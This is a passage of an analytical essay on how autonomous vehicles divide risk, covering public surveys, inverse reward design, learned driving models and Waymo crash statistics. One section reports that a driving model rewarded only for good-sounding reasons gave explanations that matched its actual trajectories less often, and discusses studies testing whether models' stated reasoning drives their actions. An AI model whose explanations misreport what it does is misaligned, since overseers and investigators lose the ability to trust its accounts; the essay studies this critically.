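All of these methods need weights, and one way to get them is to ask the public. The best-known attempts are six online surveys of 1,928 people in the United States, which Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan reported in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* in 2016. According to The Day's *Should autonomous vehicles be able to sacrifice themselves for the greater good?*, 76% of 182 respondents thought it more moral for a vehicle to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. When the sacrifice would save only one pedestrian, 23% approved. Science News reports that approval rose with the number of people saved, even when respondents imagined family members in the car with them.

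But Bonnefon and colleagues found that respondents would like other people to buy cars that would sacrifice their passengers, while preferring to ride in cars that protect their passengers no matter what. Respondents also disapproved of a law requiring the sacrifice. The researchers worried that such a law could discourage people from buying automated vehicles and so lead to more deaths, if the vehicles are safer than human drivers.

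This finding is a good reason not to let manufacturers decide on their own how to divide risk, since each has an incentive to favour its customers. It is weaker evidence about what people would buy or ride in, because the respondents were choosing between certain deaths. A passenger might refuse a car that would kill him to save others and still accept one that adds 4 in 10,000, or far less, to his risk to protect cyclists. Most people also ride in taxis without asking how the driver positions the car in its lane.

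The Moral Machine website collected judgements from millions of people around the world. It showed them cartoon-like pictures of a self-driving car that had to kill one of two groups, such as three grandfathers or four toddlers (Nyholm, 2023, *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*). Countries differed in how strongly people favoured the young over the old, and in whether people found it more acceptable to hit someone who was breaking a traffic law. The project's researchers argued that people will not use automated vehicles whose choices they find unacceptable, and that ethicists therefore cannot settle these choices among themselves.

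Nyholm discusses criticisms by the philosopher John Harris and by Nassim JafariNaimi. Harris argues that a society should decide matters of life and death through slow moral and legal deliberation, not gut reactions to cartoons, and that cars should not punish people by targeting them. JafariNaimi argues that such dilemmas reduce ethics to numbers and leave out uncertainty, the position of the people involved and long-term consequences. Harris is right that a survey cannot authorise a rule. But a careful legislature may still want to know what people think, and the differences between countries are a reason to be cautious about applying one set of weights everywhere.

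The 2017 rules of the German government's ethics commission, as Geisslinger summarises them, forbid software to distinguish between people by features such as age or sex. A specification that follows these rules therefore cannot include a preference for sparing children, no matter how many people support it. The ban does not guarantee equal protection, because perception software may detect some groups of people less reliably than others. If it detects children late, the planner will underestimate their risk even though it does not use anyone's age.

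The commission also ruled out weighing one life against another or sacrificing uninvolved people. It allowed programming that reduces the number of victims, provided it lowers everyone's risk equally. Geisslinger thinks his planner meets this condition, but his own figures make that doubtful, because the combined planner lowered harm by 23% for people in the vehicle and by 81% for pedestrians and cyclists, compared with the baseline. A condition that nobody be worse off than with an ordinary planner would be easier to meet and to check.

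Geisslinger designed a survey about risks instead of certain deaths. Each of its nine questions presented two options that gave two people different chances of injury. In the example below, an injury rated 1 is the worst possible.

| Option | Person 1 | Person 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% chance of an injury of 0.6 | No injury |
| B | 70% chance of an injury of 0.4 | 20% chance of an injury of 1 |

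Both options have a total expected harm of 0.48, but B divides it more equally and A avoids the worst injury. He calculated the weights that best fitted each person's nine answers. The average weights across 247 respondents were 53.5% for Bayes, 34.7% for maximin and 11.7% for equality. Some combination of the three principles fitted all nine answers for 80.6% of respondents, compared with about 7% expected from random answers.

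The principles describe fairly well how people think about these questions, but the average weights are much less useful. Individual weights varied widely, and an average may be a compromise that few people support. Four-fifths of the respondents were men, and most were from Germany. The probabilities in the questions were also thousands of times higher than the average risk that the planner handled in simulation, which was about 3 in 100,000 for the vehicle itself. People who want to avoid the worst injury when its chance is 20% may not care about it when the chance is one in a million.

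Kirchmair and Paulo later argued in a book that the public has to decide whom autonomous vehicles should save, as Hölzer (2025) discusses in *Enter Technico*. For ordinary driving, a better question for the public might be how much extra risk a passenger should accept to reduce a cyclist's risk by a given amount. Respondents could answer it with realistic numbers, and engineers could check whether a vehicle's planning software is consistent with the answer.

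### When the scene is new

A formula for dividing risk, like any cost function, can compare trajectories in situations that nobody listed in advance. But its probabilities come from a model trained on known situations, and the formula cannot detect when those probabilities are wrong.

Geisslinger notes that unfamiliar situations can make the prediction network less certain, which would make the planner more careful. But Tolksdorf and colleagues found that the same network often predicted physically impossible movements and was overconfident about the first moments of a prediction, even in the collection of scenarios its developers had trained it for. When a prediction required too much acceleration, they replaced it with one in which the road user kept its speed and rate of turn.

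Such errors can change who bears the risk. Suppose the cyclist's real risk is three times the model's estimate on both trajectories. Trajectory A then puts a risk of 2 on the passenger and 24 on the cyclist, while B puts 6 and 18. B now has the lower total, but a planner that minimises total risk still picks A because it relies on the wrong estimates. A planner that protects the worst-off person picks B with either set of numbers. This is a practical reason to give that principle some weight when the person at greater risk is also the one whose movements are hardest to predict.

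Some risks are missing from the formula. The Munich planner does not consider animals, so it would have the same trouble with a loose horse as the rulebook does. Both it and the collective planner leave out collisions between other road users. If the vehicle forces a cyclist into the path of a truck, neither planner counts the risk of the truck hitting the cyclist. Better probabilities would not fix this, because the formula has no term for such collisions.

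The formula is therefore a better guide than a list for new combinations of familiar things, such as a cyclist and a truck at an unusual junction. It may be no better for objects that are new to the model. For those, a developer can set a minimum for the network's estimate of collision probability. The vehicle would sometimes slow down for a rolling tyre, but it would not pass close to an unfamiliar object just because the network estimated a near-zero probability of collision.

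## Learning what the written objective leaves out

Most drivers would slow down for a loose horse and give it plenty of room, though few could state the rule they were following or the distance it requires. People can often judge a manoeuvre more easily than they can write down what makes it good. A developer could therefore train software on many such judgements, or on examples of good driving, and let it infer the considerations that nobody managed to specify.

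In 2014, Goodall proposed that vehicles learn from examples what written rules leave out. He drew an analogy with machine translation, where programs that learned from examples had done much better than rules written by experts. In the first phase of his plan, the vehicle follows broad agreed rules. In the second, a neural network learns from simulated and recorded crashes and near-crashes, which people score as more or less ethical without the time pressure of a real crash. The agreed rules still limit the vehicle's behavior, and the network guides only the choices they leave open. In the third phase, engineers extract rules from the trained network and state them in plain language, so that investigators can learn why a vehicle acted as it did. Goodall acknowledged that extracted rules do not represent every decision accurately and can be very complex.

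He wrote that the second phase needed software that did not yet exist. Developers now have such software, but they train it mostly on ordinary driving instead of scored crashes.

### Copying human drivers

In imitation learning, a network receives recorded sensor data and learns to output the trajectory that the human driver took, so nobody has to specify penalties for different trajectories. Goodall's example was ALVINN, an early automated vehicle at Carnegie Mellon University, which learned to steer from two minutes of watching a driver. The method assumes that a new situation resembles the recorded ones closely enough for a similar response to work, but the network outputs a trajectory even when that assumption is false.

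Imitation can also fail in familiar situations. One reason is the copycat problem, in which a network learns to repeat its last action instead of reacting to the scene. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) names it as one of two key challenges in training driving models. Suppose a car waits 30 seconds at a red light and the recording contains ten actions per second. A network that always repeats the previous action is right 299 times out of 300, but it never drives off when the light turns green.

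A more basic objection is that imitation teaches a vehicle what people do, which may differ from what they would defend. Goodall points out that a driver might push a nearby car into oncoming traffic to avoid his own collision. More commonly, drivers speed and pass cyclists too closely. Developers can train only on careful drivers and add constraints for rules that are easy to state, such as speed limits. These measures work for bad habits that someone has noticed, but the vehicle could easily still learn a slight tendency to leave cyclists less room than cars.

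### Inferring costs from driving

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a cost function that would explain the recorded driving. Suppose a driver waits 4 seconds to pass a cyclist with 1.5 metres of room instead of 1 metre, but on another day will not wait 20 seconds for the same extra room. If she cares only about time and room, the extra half metre is worth between 4 and 20 seconds to her, and more observations would narrow the range.

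A planner with this weight can compare delays and gaps on roads outside the recordings, so the method should generalise better than imitation. But it assumes that the driver weighs the terms the engineer listed, and does so fairly consistently. If she waited because the cyclist was a wobbling child, the software would still attribute her choice to distance. The inferred function, like a hand-written one, also leaves out horses unless some term covers them. Developers can at least check the inferred weights as they would hand-written ones, for instance by calculating the indifference point.

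### Training on comparisons

Developers can also ask people which of two manoeuvres is better. This comes closer to what people endorse, because they can take their time and do not have to drive that way themselves. The usual model gives each trajectory a score *R* and assumes that the probability of someone preferring trajectory A to trajectory B is

$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(R(A)-R(B))}}$$

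If two options have equal scores, each has a predicted 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring option's chance to 73%, and a lead of three points raises it to 95%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit people's answers, and the planner then uses the scores as a reward. This assumes that patterns in the compared pairs also hold for pairs that nobody compared.

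*The Ethical Decision Head* (Mbrice, Ali and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to unavoidable collisions. It described each of 200 scenarios with 40 numbers, covering details such as the vehicle's speed, its passengers and the pedestrians in each direction. The software could keep the vehicle on course, swerve left or swerve right, but it could not choose to brake, even to soften the impact.

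A codebook gave the correct answer to each scenario under two moral theories. The utilitarian answer was to hit the fewest pedestrians. The Kantian answer was always to keep going, on the grounds that swerving into someone uses that person as a means to an end. Separately, two people from a college population, neither formally trained in these theories, compared pairs of manoeuvres. Their preferences made up 70% of the reward, and fixed safety terms made up the rest.

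After training, the software gave the utilitarian answer in 17 of the 40 test scenarios (42.5%). Without the human comparisons, its accuracy peaked at 90.3%. Mbrice and colleagues conclude that the raters rewarded self-sacrifice over saving the most people, and that the software learned this preference accurately.

The results do not establish that the software learned the raters' preferences. After training, it never swerved left, which was the correct answer in half of the 200 scenarios, but it did swerve right. A reluctance to cause harm by swerving should affect both directions equally. Unless self-sacrifice usually meant going right, it seems at least as likely that the scoring network had fitted noise in two people's answers. Mbrice and colleagues describe the network as overfitting to noise. Testing whether the software learned the raters' preferences would require comparing its choices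 with their judgements on new scenarios. The 42.5% measures agreement with the codebook.

The 90.3% is also weak evidence. It does not match a whole number of the 40 test scenarios, so it is probably an average from training. In that run, the software also learned from an existing formula, which removes the main reason for learning. The Kantian run had only one correct answer, and Mbrice and colleagues treat it only as a check that training worked. They used the CARLA driving simulator for the format of the 40 numbers and for an illustration, and no simulated car drove through the scenarios. They acknowledge that two raters cannot represent people in general. The paper mostly illustrates how hard it is to distinguish a learned moral preference from a training fault.

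### Treating the written objective as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats a written objective as evidence of what the designer wanted in the situations she considered. In other situations, the objective may be weak evidence of what she wanted, and the software should then be cautious.

Let *w̃* be the written weights, *w* the weights the designer would really want, and *ξ̃* the trajectory that the written weights produce in the design scenes. In terms of costs, the central assumption is

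$$P(\tilde w\mid w)\propto e^{-\beta\,C_w(\tilde\xi)}$$

Here *C*<sub>*w*</sub> is the cost under the true weights, and *β* measures how good the designer is at writing objectives. The designer is thus likely to write weights that produce good driving in the scenes she has in mind. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible set of true weights.

Suppose the design scenes contain a cyclist but no horse. The designer sets a penalty of 1 point per second of delay and 50 points for passing the cyclist closely, so the car waits 8 seconds until it can pass with more room. She writes nothing about horses. The software starts with a 90% probability that the true penalty for passing a cyclist closely is 0 and a 10% probability that it is 50, and it starts with the same probabilities for a horse. Let *β* be 1.

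If the penalty for passing the cyclist closely were zero, the designer would have made the car wait 8 seconds for no reason. The formula gives this a chance of about 1 in 3,000, so the probability of a zero penalty falls from 90% to 0.3%. For the horse, penalties of 0 and 50 produce identical driving in the design scenes, so the omission is no evidence that horses do not matter. The probabilities stay at 90% for a penalty of 0 and 10% for a penalty of 50.

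| | Cyclist | Horse |
|---|---|---|
| Written cost of passing closely | 50 | 0 |
| Average of the possible true costs | about 50 | 5 |
| Highest possible true cost | 50 | 50 |
| Cost of waiting 8 seconds | 8 | 8 |

A planner that takes the objective literally passes the horse closely because 0 is less than 8, and one that uses the average does the same because 5 is less than 8. A planner that assumes the highest possible penalty waits. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues plan for the worst case because averaging discards the uncertainty their method was meant to find.

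They tested this in a simple grid world, where a robot had to cross dirt and grass to reach a target. The test maps also contained lava, which the objective did not mention. The cautious robot entered the lava much less often than one that followed the objective literally, even when it had only raw observations and no label for lava. Both robots did worse when a classifier sorted every square into dirt, grass or target, because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target. A vehicle could have the same problem if its perception system labelled a horse as a parked car, since the planner would have no sign that the object was unfamiliar.

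Worst-case planning also avoids new things that are harmless or good. In the example above, the car would wait up to 50 seconds rather than pass close to a drifting balloon. The planner also needs a baseline. If the baseline is the robot's starting position, a very uncertain robot tends to stay where it is, which is dangerous on a railway crossing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got better results when the baseline was typical behaviour from the design scenes, but they attributed this to the similarity between their test and training maps.

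The method also needs a set of possible objectives that includes something close to the right one. If the true penalty for frightening the horse were 5,000, a planner limited to penalties of 50 or less would still pass close to it once the wait became too long.

### Searching for scenes where objectives disagree

*Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) uses the same kind of uncertainty while the designer can still change the objective. The software keeps a set of plausible objectives, generates many scenes, and picks the one where the designer's adjustments should narrow the set the most. She adjusts the weights until the car behaves well in that scene, and the process repeats.

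In the horse example, a scene with an 8-second wait would be informative because a car with a cost of 0 would pass closely, while one with a cost of 50 would wait. A scene with a 60-second wait would not help distinguish between the two costs, because both cars would pass.

He and Dragan tested the method on a simulated car that had to merge into the leftmost lane among traffic cones and cars moving at constant speed. The objective had six terms, covering speed, control effort, lane position, other cars, obstacles and the edge of the road. Fourteen robotics experts from the researchers' own institution spent 10 minutes learning the terms and then designed weights for them over four rounds. The experts tried three ways of choosing the next scene, which were to pick one at random, the most crowded one or the most informative one.

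He and Dragan counted violations such as collisions, driving off the road and stopping. The weights designed with the most informative scenes caused the fewest violations in other scenes. Some useful scenes looked easy. In one, the car crashed on a fairly empty road with only two other vehicles on it. In other useful scenes, the car narrowly avoided a collision without breaking any of the seven criteria, so a search for violations alone would have missed the problem.

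This is good evidence that choosing scenes well helps designers, though the task was small and the other cars never reacted. The search is also limited to scenes its generator can produce. He and Dragan varied only the positions of cars and obstacles, so their system could not have proposed a scene with a horse. They acknowledge that failures remain possible if the road differs drastically from the design scenes. Their method is best suited to new combinations of familiar objects, and a vehicle still needs something like inverse reward design to make it cautious around unfamiliar ones.

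### What driving models do in rare scenes

Developers increasingly use vision-language-action models, which take in camera images and output both text about the scene and a trajectory. They hope that training on general text and images will teach the model something about horses, even if its driving recordings contain none.

*Alpamayo-R1* (2025), a paper from the chip company NVIDIA, describes a driving model and explains that models trained by imitation remain brittle in rare, dangerous situations. The model's training and test data came from 80,000 hours of driving in 25 countries, and 700,000 video clips had labels linking the driver's decision to its causes.

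On difficult scenes, reasoning in text improved planning accuracy by 12%. The best of six predicted trajectories was on average 0.87 metres from the human driver's over the next six seconds, compared with 0.99 metres for a model without reasoning. Accuracy here means closeness to a human driver, so the objection to imitation applies to the test as well as the training.

NVIDIA also let the model drive in 75 difficult simulated scenarios. It left the road in 11% of them, compared with 17% for the model without reasoning, and came too close to another road user in 3%, compared with 4%. The second difference amounts to about one scenario. Counting only close encounters that were the car's fault, the distance between incidents was almost the same, at 0.87 and 0.86 kilometres. The results suggest that reasoning helped the car stay on the road, but there is little sign that it made the car safer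 for other people.

KE:SAI's model, released in November 2026, scored higher than Alpamayo 1 and 1.5 in the same simulator. It has 68 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), while Alpamayo 1.5 has about 10 billion. Driving well in simulation evidently does not require a large model that reasons in text, though such a model could still do better in scenes the simulator lacks.

Having too few rare scenes in the data is a serious problem for any of these models. At an average of 25 mph, NVIDIA's 80,000 hours of data cover 2 million miles. Cruise estimated that a collision like the one in San Francisco happens once every 10 million to 100 million miles, so the expected number in NVIDIA's data is between 0.02 and 0.2. Larger fleets collect more examples, but Waymo's cars still failed in construction zones, which are far more common than a pedestrian trapped under a car.

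Developers can partly compensate by choosing which examples to train on. NVIDIA's later training favoured examples where the model's own preferences disagreed with the reward, an idea similar to He and Dragan's search. But this works only with scenes that someone has recorded or simulated.

### Whether the stated reasons match the driving

A model that gives its reasons in words seems to fit Goodall's third phase. NVIDIA presents the text as a way to tell whether a failure came from perception, reasoning or the choice of action. This diagnosis works only if the text reflects how the model arrived at its trajectory.

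NVIDIA's training results show that the reasons a model gives can differ from how it drives. NVIDIA trained a small version of Alpamayo-R1 with different rewards. Another AI model graded the quality of the reasons, and simple rules checked whether the manoeuvre described in the text matched the trajectory.

| Rewards in the additional training | Quality of reasons, out of 5 | Match with trajectory, out of 1 | Close encounters |
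|---|---|---|---|
| No additional training | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
| Good reasons | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| Good reasons and matching | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
| Good reasons, matching and safety | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

Rewarding the model only for good reasons made its written reasoning more convincing but less accurate about what the car would do. Adding a reward for matching that reasoning to the car's actions fixed much of this. The largest drop in close encounters came with the safety reward, which penalised unsafe trajectories. Engineers had written that penalty by hand, and it still mattered in a model meant to learn from data.

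A match between the reasons and the action does not prove that the reasons caused the action, since a network can produce both from the same images. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of these models, notes that in some designs the trajectory does not explicitly depend on the text.

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested whether a model's written reasoning affects its driving by editing the text before the model produced its trajectory. An edit might, for example, replace a sentence about stopping for a pedestrian with one saying that the path was clear. They subtracted the effect of a harmless paraphrase and compared the result with the effect of blanking the cameras. In Alpamayo 1.5, the most effective edit moved the trajectory by an average of 0.64 metres,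 about a fifth of the 3.28 metres from blanking the cameras. Two other models, AutoVLA and ORION, generally reacted more to removing the text than to changing its meaning.

The researchers also checked unedited outputs in which the text announced a move to the left or right. Alpamayo 1.5's trajectory ended on the stated side in 71 of 155 scenes, no better than chance. AutoVLA's did so in 66 of 74 scenes from the same dataset and in 187 of 202 from another. The test may wrongly count some brief manoeuvres as mismatches, because a car that moves left around a parked truck can be back in its lane by the end. AutoVLA's text usually gives the correct direction even though its meaning has little effect on the trajectory, so an investigator could easily mistake the text for an explanation of why the car moved that way.

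Other studies disagree about whether Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning affects its driving. In *CausalDriveBench* (2026), text calling for emergency braking, a turn or hard acceleration led to nearly the same trajectory whenever the model also had camera images or the car's recent motion. But *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) cites another evaluation, VLADriveBench, which found that the model's reasoning shapes its actions. The experiments used different scenes and methods, and it seems most plausible that the reasoning has a modest influence, as Manalu and colleagues measured.

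Developers can train a model to connect its stated reasoning more closely to its trajectory. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) describes a reward for reasoning that makes the model more confident in its own trajectory. This encourages consistency, but the reasoning and trajectory can match and both be wrong. *Drive the Thoughts* proposes checking during the drive whether the two agree. If they don't, the vehicle could reasonably slow down or switch to another planner, but agreement alone would not establish that the trajectory is safe.

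### Fixed checks around a learned planner

NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* describes pairing its learned model, Alpamayo, with independent safety checks. According to Nikkei Business's *E2E Autonomous Driving Summit Seminar Review* (2026), in the design NVIDIA presented in September 2026, a conventional planner and a reasoning model each propose a trajectory, and a separate layer evaluates them and picks one. A diagram in NVIDIA's product brief for Halos, its safety system, also shows a fallback plan.

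This resembles Goodall's second phase, with learning inside fixed limits. It should catch many obvious errors, such as a trajectory through a detected pedestrian. But the layer that picks a trajectory needs criteria, and these can have the same gaps as any other written objective. If they contain no term for animals, the layer may reject a learned trajectory that waits for the horse and choose a conventional one that doesn't. A safer design would let either planner trigger more caution, and require stronger evidence to override it.

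The model in the car may also differ from the one that developers studied. NVIDIA's newest model, Alpamayo 2 Super, has 34 billion parameters, and the company compresses it to about 2 billion for use in vehicles. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* warns that a faster model can keep the improved performance but lose the connection between reasons and actions. Developers should therefore test that connection again on the compressed model.

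### Finding and correcting a learned priority

An engineer can find and change a hand-written weight, but a neural network may spread the same priority over millions of parameters. Gros, Kester and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Ethical Challenges in Automated Vehicles*, argue that this makes mistakes hard to explain in court and hard to correct. Even after someone finds bad examples in the training data, removing their influence can disturb other behaviour. The researchers recommend combining neural networks with explicit models and a written ethical goal function, which people can inspect and revise.

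Goodall warned that a manufacturer could hide a preference for its own passengers in a neural network, and that only long-term crash trends would reveal it. If the preference raised injuries to people outside the vehicle by 10%, about 400 of them would have to be hurt before regulators could clearly distinguish the increase from chance, even if they knew exactly how many injuries to expect.

Hand-written priorities can also be hard to trace, as Waymo's school-bus violations showed. A developer can measure a network's priorities without understanding its parameters by running it through thousands of simulated encounters and recording how much extra risk it imposes on passengers to protect a cyclist. These tests would reveal the hidden preference Goodall described much sooner than crash records would.

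Correcting the preference is harder, because more training may fix the tested scenes but change the behaviour in others. The developer therefore has to repeat the measurements after every update. A limit outside the network is easier to verify, and it is the better choice for priorities that people can state clearly, such as a minimum distance from cyclists. Learning is most useful for judgements that nobody can yet put into a rule, which are also the hardest to check.

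## Deciding whether the behaviour is good enough for public roads

However a developer sets a vehicle's priorities, someone has to decide whether it may drive among people who had no part in choosing them. That could be a regulator, an insurer, a city official or the developer's own safety board. It makes sense to ask first for the evidence that is easiest to gather, because a review on paper can expose a bad specification before it endangers anyone.

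### Evidence from before release

A written statement of priorities should give the order of the rules, the threshold at which each one takes effect, the weights that apply when the vehicle cannot meet every limit, and the crash probability at which the planner would still set off. It should also mark every priority that the engineers filled in themselves. A statement that safety comes first is nearly useless, because developers could sign it whether their car brakes for every plastic bag or squeezes past cyclists.

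Waymo (2026) says it holds a formal safety review before deploying its software and has published its acceptance criteria. It also prepares a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk. Anyone judging the specification also needs to know what the vehicle does when two reasonable aims conflict.

Scenario tests can check whether the vehicle follows the statement. The most informative tests are pairs of scenarios that differ in one fact, such as a stop in an empty side street and the same stop across the exit of a fire station. If the vehicle behaves identically in both, its planner probably doesn't account for blocking a fire engine. The examiner should choose some of the scenarios and keep them secret, since a developer can tune the software to pass a known list.

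Simulation covers situations that are too rare or too dangerous to stage. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its own software. The software avoided every collision when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond. These results are encouraging, but human mistakes caused all these crashes, so replaying them would not show failures that only a driverless fleet can produce, such as a hundred robotaxis waiting for remote workers during a power cut. An examiner should ask for simulations of those failures.

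### What the crash studies found

The best independent evidence from real roads comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a nonprofit funded by American car insurers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) uses data from 2021 to 2024 to compare the crash reports that companies must send to NHTSA with state databases of crashes that human drivers reported to the police.

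Crash records for driverless cars and human drivers are hard to compare because companies had to report even a scraped undercarriage, while about half of all human crashes go unreported. The researchers removed duplicates and incidents that were not really crashes, then read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that a crash counted if an airbag deployed, but not if somebody complained of pain and then left the scene. Only 22% of 736 crashes passed this test.

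Waymo was the only company that disclosed its mileage. Smart Cities Dive reports that Waymo's vehicles had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million miles. That was 68% lower than the rate of 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, but the sample there was small.

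With 64 crashes, a 95% confidence interval for the reduction is about 60% to 76%. The researchers' judgement about which crashes to count could matter more than chance. If they had counted twice as many of Waymo's crashes, the reduction would have been 37%. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) used a language model to apply a written standard to the federal reports. The model classified 26.8% of them as reportable or possibly reportable, compared with 21.6% for IIHS. Raising Waymo's count in proportion gives a reduction of about 61%.

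Jang also found that the descriptions in the reports, which the companies write, often leave out facts that appear elsewhere on the form. The model classed 18% of crashes with an airbag deployment as not reportable because the description never mentioned the airbag. Anyone who relied on the descriptions alone would count too few crashes.

The newest peer-reviewed comparison that Waymo lists is by its own researchers, Kusano and colleagues (2025), and covers 56.7 million driverless miles. They counted crashes with injuries or airbag deployments, which are harder to overlook than minor damage. They compared these with crashes of human-driven passenger vehicles on ordinary streets in the same cities, giving more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most. They also raised the number of human injury crashes because about 32% are never reported to the police. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats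 Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out* reports the results as 85% fewer suspected serious injuries, 92% fewer pedestrian crashes and 96% fewer crashes at intersections.

Waymo has since applied the method to 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026, and reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. Without the correction for unreported human crashes, the reduction would still be about 74%. IIHS found 81% fewer injury crashes with its own method. This agreement is reassuring, although both studies depend on Waymo's mileage and crash reports. In San Francisco, Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes and IIHS reports a 35% reduction, but the IIHS figure includes minor crashes and, as Streetsblog USA (2026) notes, may reflect inconsistencies in what people report to the police.

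Part of the safety benefit comes from cars driving with nobody inside. Jang found that the vehicle was empty in 52% of driverless crashes. Among the more serious crashes, somebody was hurt in 44% when the automated vehicle had people in it, 14% when it was empty and 66% when a human was driving. Empty vehicles accounted for about 42% of the difference in severity between automated and human crashes. Waymo's best answer is that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes with an airbag deployment also fell by 82%.

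Newer cars seem to explain little of Waymo's lower claim rate. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises an insurance study of 25.3 million Waymo miles, in which Waymo had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims than the latest generation of human-driven cars. According to Washington's *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* (2026), insurers still want more credible data on the frequency, size and causes of claims.

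### How many miles would show fewer deaths

Waymo acknowledges that it has not driven far enough to compare deaths. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, give a formula for the distance *n* that a fleet must drive without a death:

$$n=\frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln(R)}$$

Here *C* is the required confidence and *R* is the probability of driving one mile without a death. They calculated 275 million miles for 95% confidence, using the American death rate for 2013. NHTSA (2026) estimates that the rate in 2025 was 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles. For 99% confidence,

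$$n=\frac{\ln(0.01)}{\ln(1-0.000000011)}\approx 419\text{ million miles}$$

*US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History* (Potter) gives a rate of 1.02 deaths per 100 million miles for the first half of 2026. At that rate, a fleet as deadly as human drivers would have a 1% chance of covering 451 million miles without a death.

Even a very safe fleet could easily fail this test. If its vehicles were five times as safe as human drivers, they would still have about a 60% chance of at least one death within 419 million miles. Each death raises the distance required:

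| Deaths so far | Miles for 95% confidence | Miles for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 272 million | 419 million |
| 1 | 431 million | 603 million |
| 2 | 572 million | 764 million |

Waymo's record includes a death if every crash involving its vehicles counts. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a group of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. The Waymo was not at fault, but death figures for human drivers also include crashes they did not cause, so leaving this one out would bias the comparison.

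The national rate is also an imperfect benchmark. It counts each death once, even if two vehicles were involved, whereas a fleet's record includes every fatal crash involving any of its vehicles. Police-reported crashes involve 1.8 vehicles on average. If that also holds for fatal crashes, the fair benchmark is about 2 deaths per 100 million miles, and 233 million miles without a death would be enough. The national rate also includes motorcycles and country roads, so a fleet of city taxis should be compared with a local rate.

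Waymo drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026 and at that pace would pass 419 million in the spring of 2027. But those miles come from many versions of the software, and *Certified Control* (2021) argues that a change to the code invalidates the statistical evidence from earlier miles. That is too strict for a small correction, which leaves most of the driving behaviour unchanged, but fair for a release that changes how the vehicle predicts other road users. If Waymo made one such change every two months, each version would drive about 33 million miles, less than a tenth of the 419 million required.

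Prior evidence can reduce the number of test miles needed. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) uses a Bayesian method that combines the miles driven with what the assessor already had good reason to believe. In one example, it requires 69 million miles without a death, where RAND's method requires 275 million. The saving depends on the earlier evidence being sound, and it disappears if people die. In an example with 43 deaths, the Bayesian method requires 10 to 20 times as many miles as the alternatives.

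### Harms that a crash rate leaves out

The crash rate does not count a vehicle that drives past a stopped school bus without hitting a child, or one that holds up an ambulance, even if the patient dies. Waymo's comparison also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its vehicle, because police databases do not list vehicles that made no contact. If a Waymo forced a cyclist into a ditch without touching the cyclist, the comparison would not include the injury.

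The studies also do not cover the conditions in which Waymo's best-known recent failures occurred. IIHS's data end in 2024, before the software release that made vehicles pass school buses. Waymo's comparison includes only ordinary streets, not the freeways where vehicles entered construction zones.

Crash data do reveal something about how harm is shared. These are Waymo's figures for injury crashes up to June 2026:

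| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 |
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 |
| Front of one vehicle into the rear of another | 169 | 88 |

Injury crashes fell for every group in the table, so there is no sign that Waymo protects its passengers by injuring more pedestrians or cyclists. Rear-end crashes fell least and now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. Jang found that in the more serious rear-end crashes, automated vehicles were struck about eight times as often as they struck someone else. Hard braking could contribute to this. But IIHS found that other drivers hit Waymos from behind 40% less often per mile than they hit human-driven vehicles, so the older finding that automated vehicles were 4.8 times as likely to be struck this way does not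 seem to apply to Waymo.

These totals cannot show how the planner divides risk in a close call. A fleet could prevent 86% of injury crashes with cyclists and still give them too little room whenever a truck is on the other side. Federal reports also record only the worst injury in a crash, not how many people were hurt at each level of severity.

Developers should keep separate records of illegal manoeuvres, minutes of delay to emergency vehicles, and times when somebody had to move the vehicle by hand. They should report these per encounter rather than per mile. If a vehicle met 2,995 stopped school buses in a row without illegally passing any, RAND's formula would give 95% confidence that it illegally passes fewer than one in 1,000. A large fleet could probably meet that many buses within weeks. Developers can collect evidence about many non-crash harms far faster than evidence about deaths,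 and they have little excuse for not publishing it.

### How two recalls exposed gaps

In the United States, recalls of automated vehicles are usually software updates. The recall filings are among the few public records of how developers find gaps in a specification. Miller (2026), in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*, reports that Waymo's June 2026 recall followed several incidents in which vehicles drove past closed ramps. The table compares that recall with the earlier one over school buses.

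| | Stopped school buses | Freeway construction zones |
|---|---|---|
| What the vehicles did | Stopped correctly, then sometimes drove on past the extended stop arm | Drove past closures into work areas |
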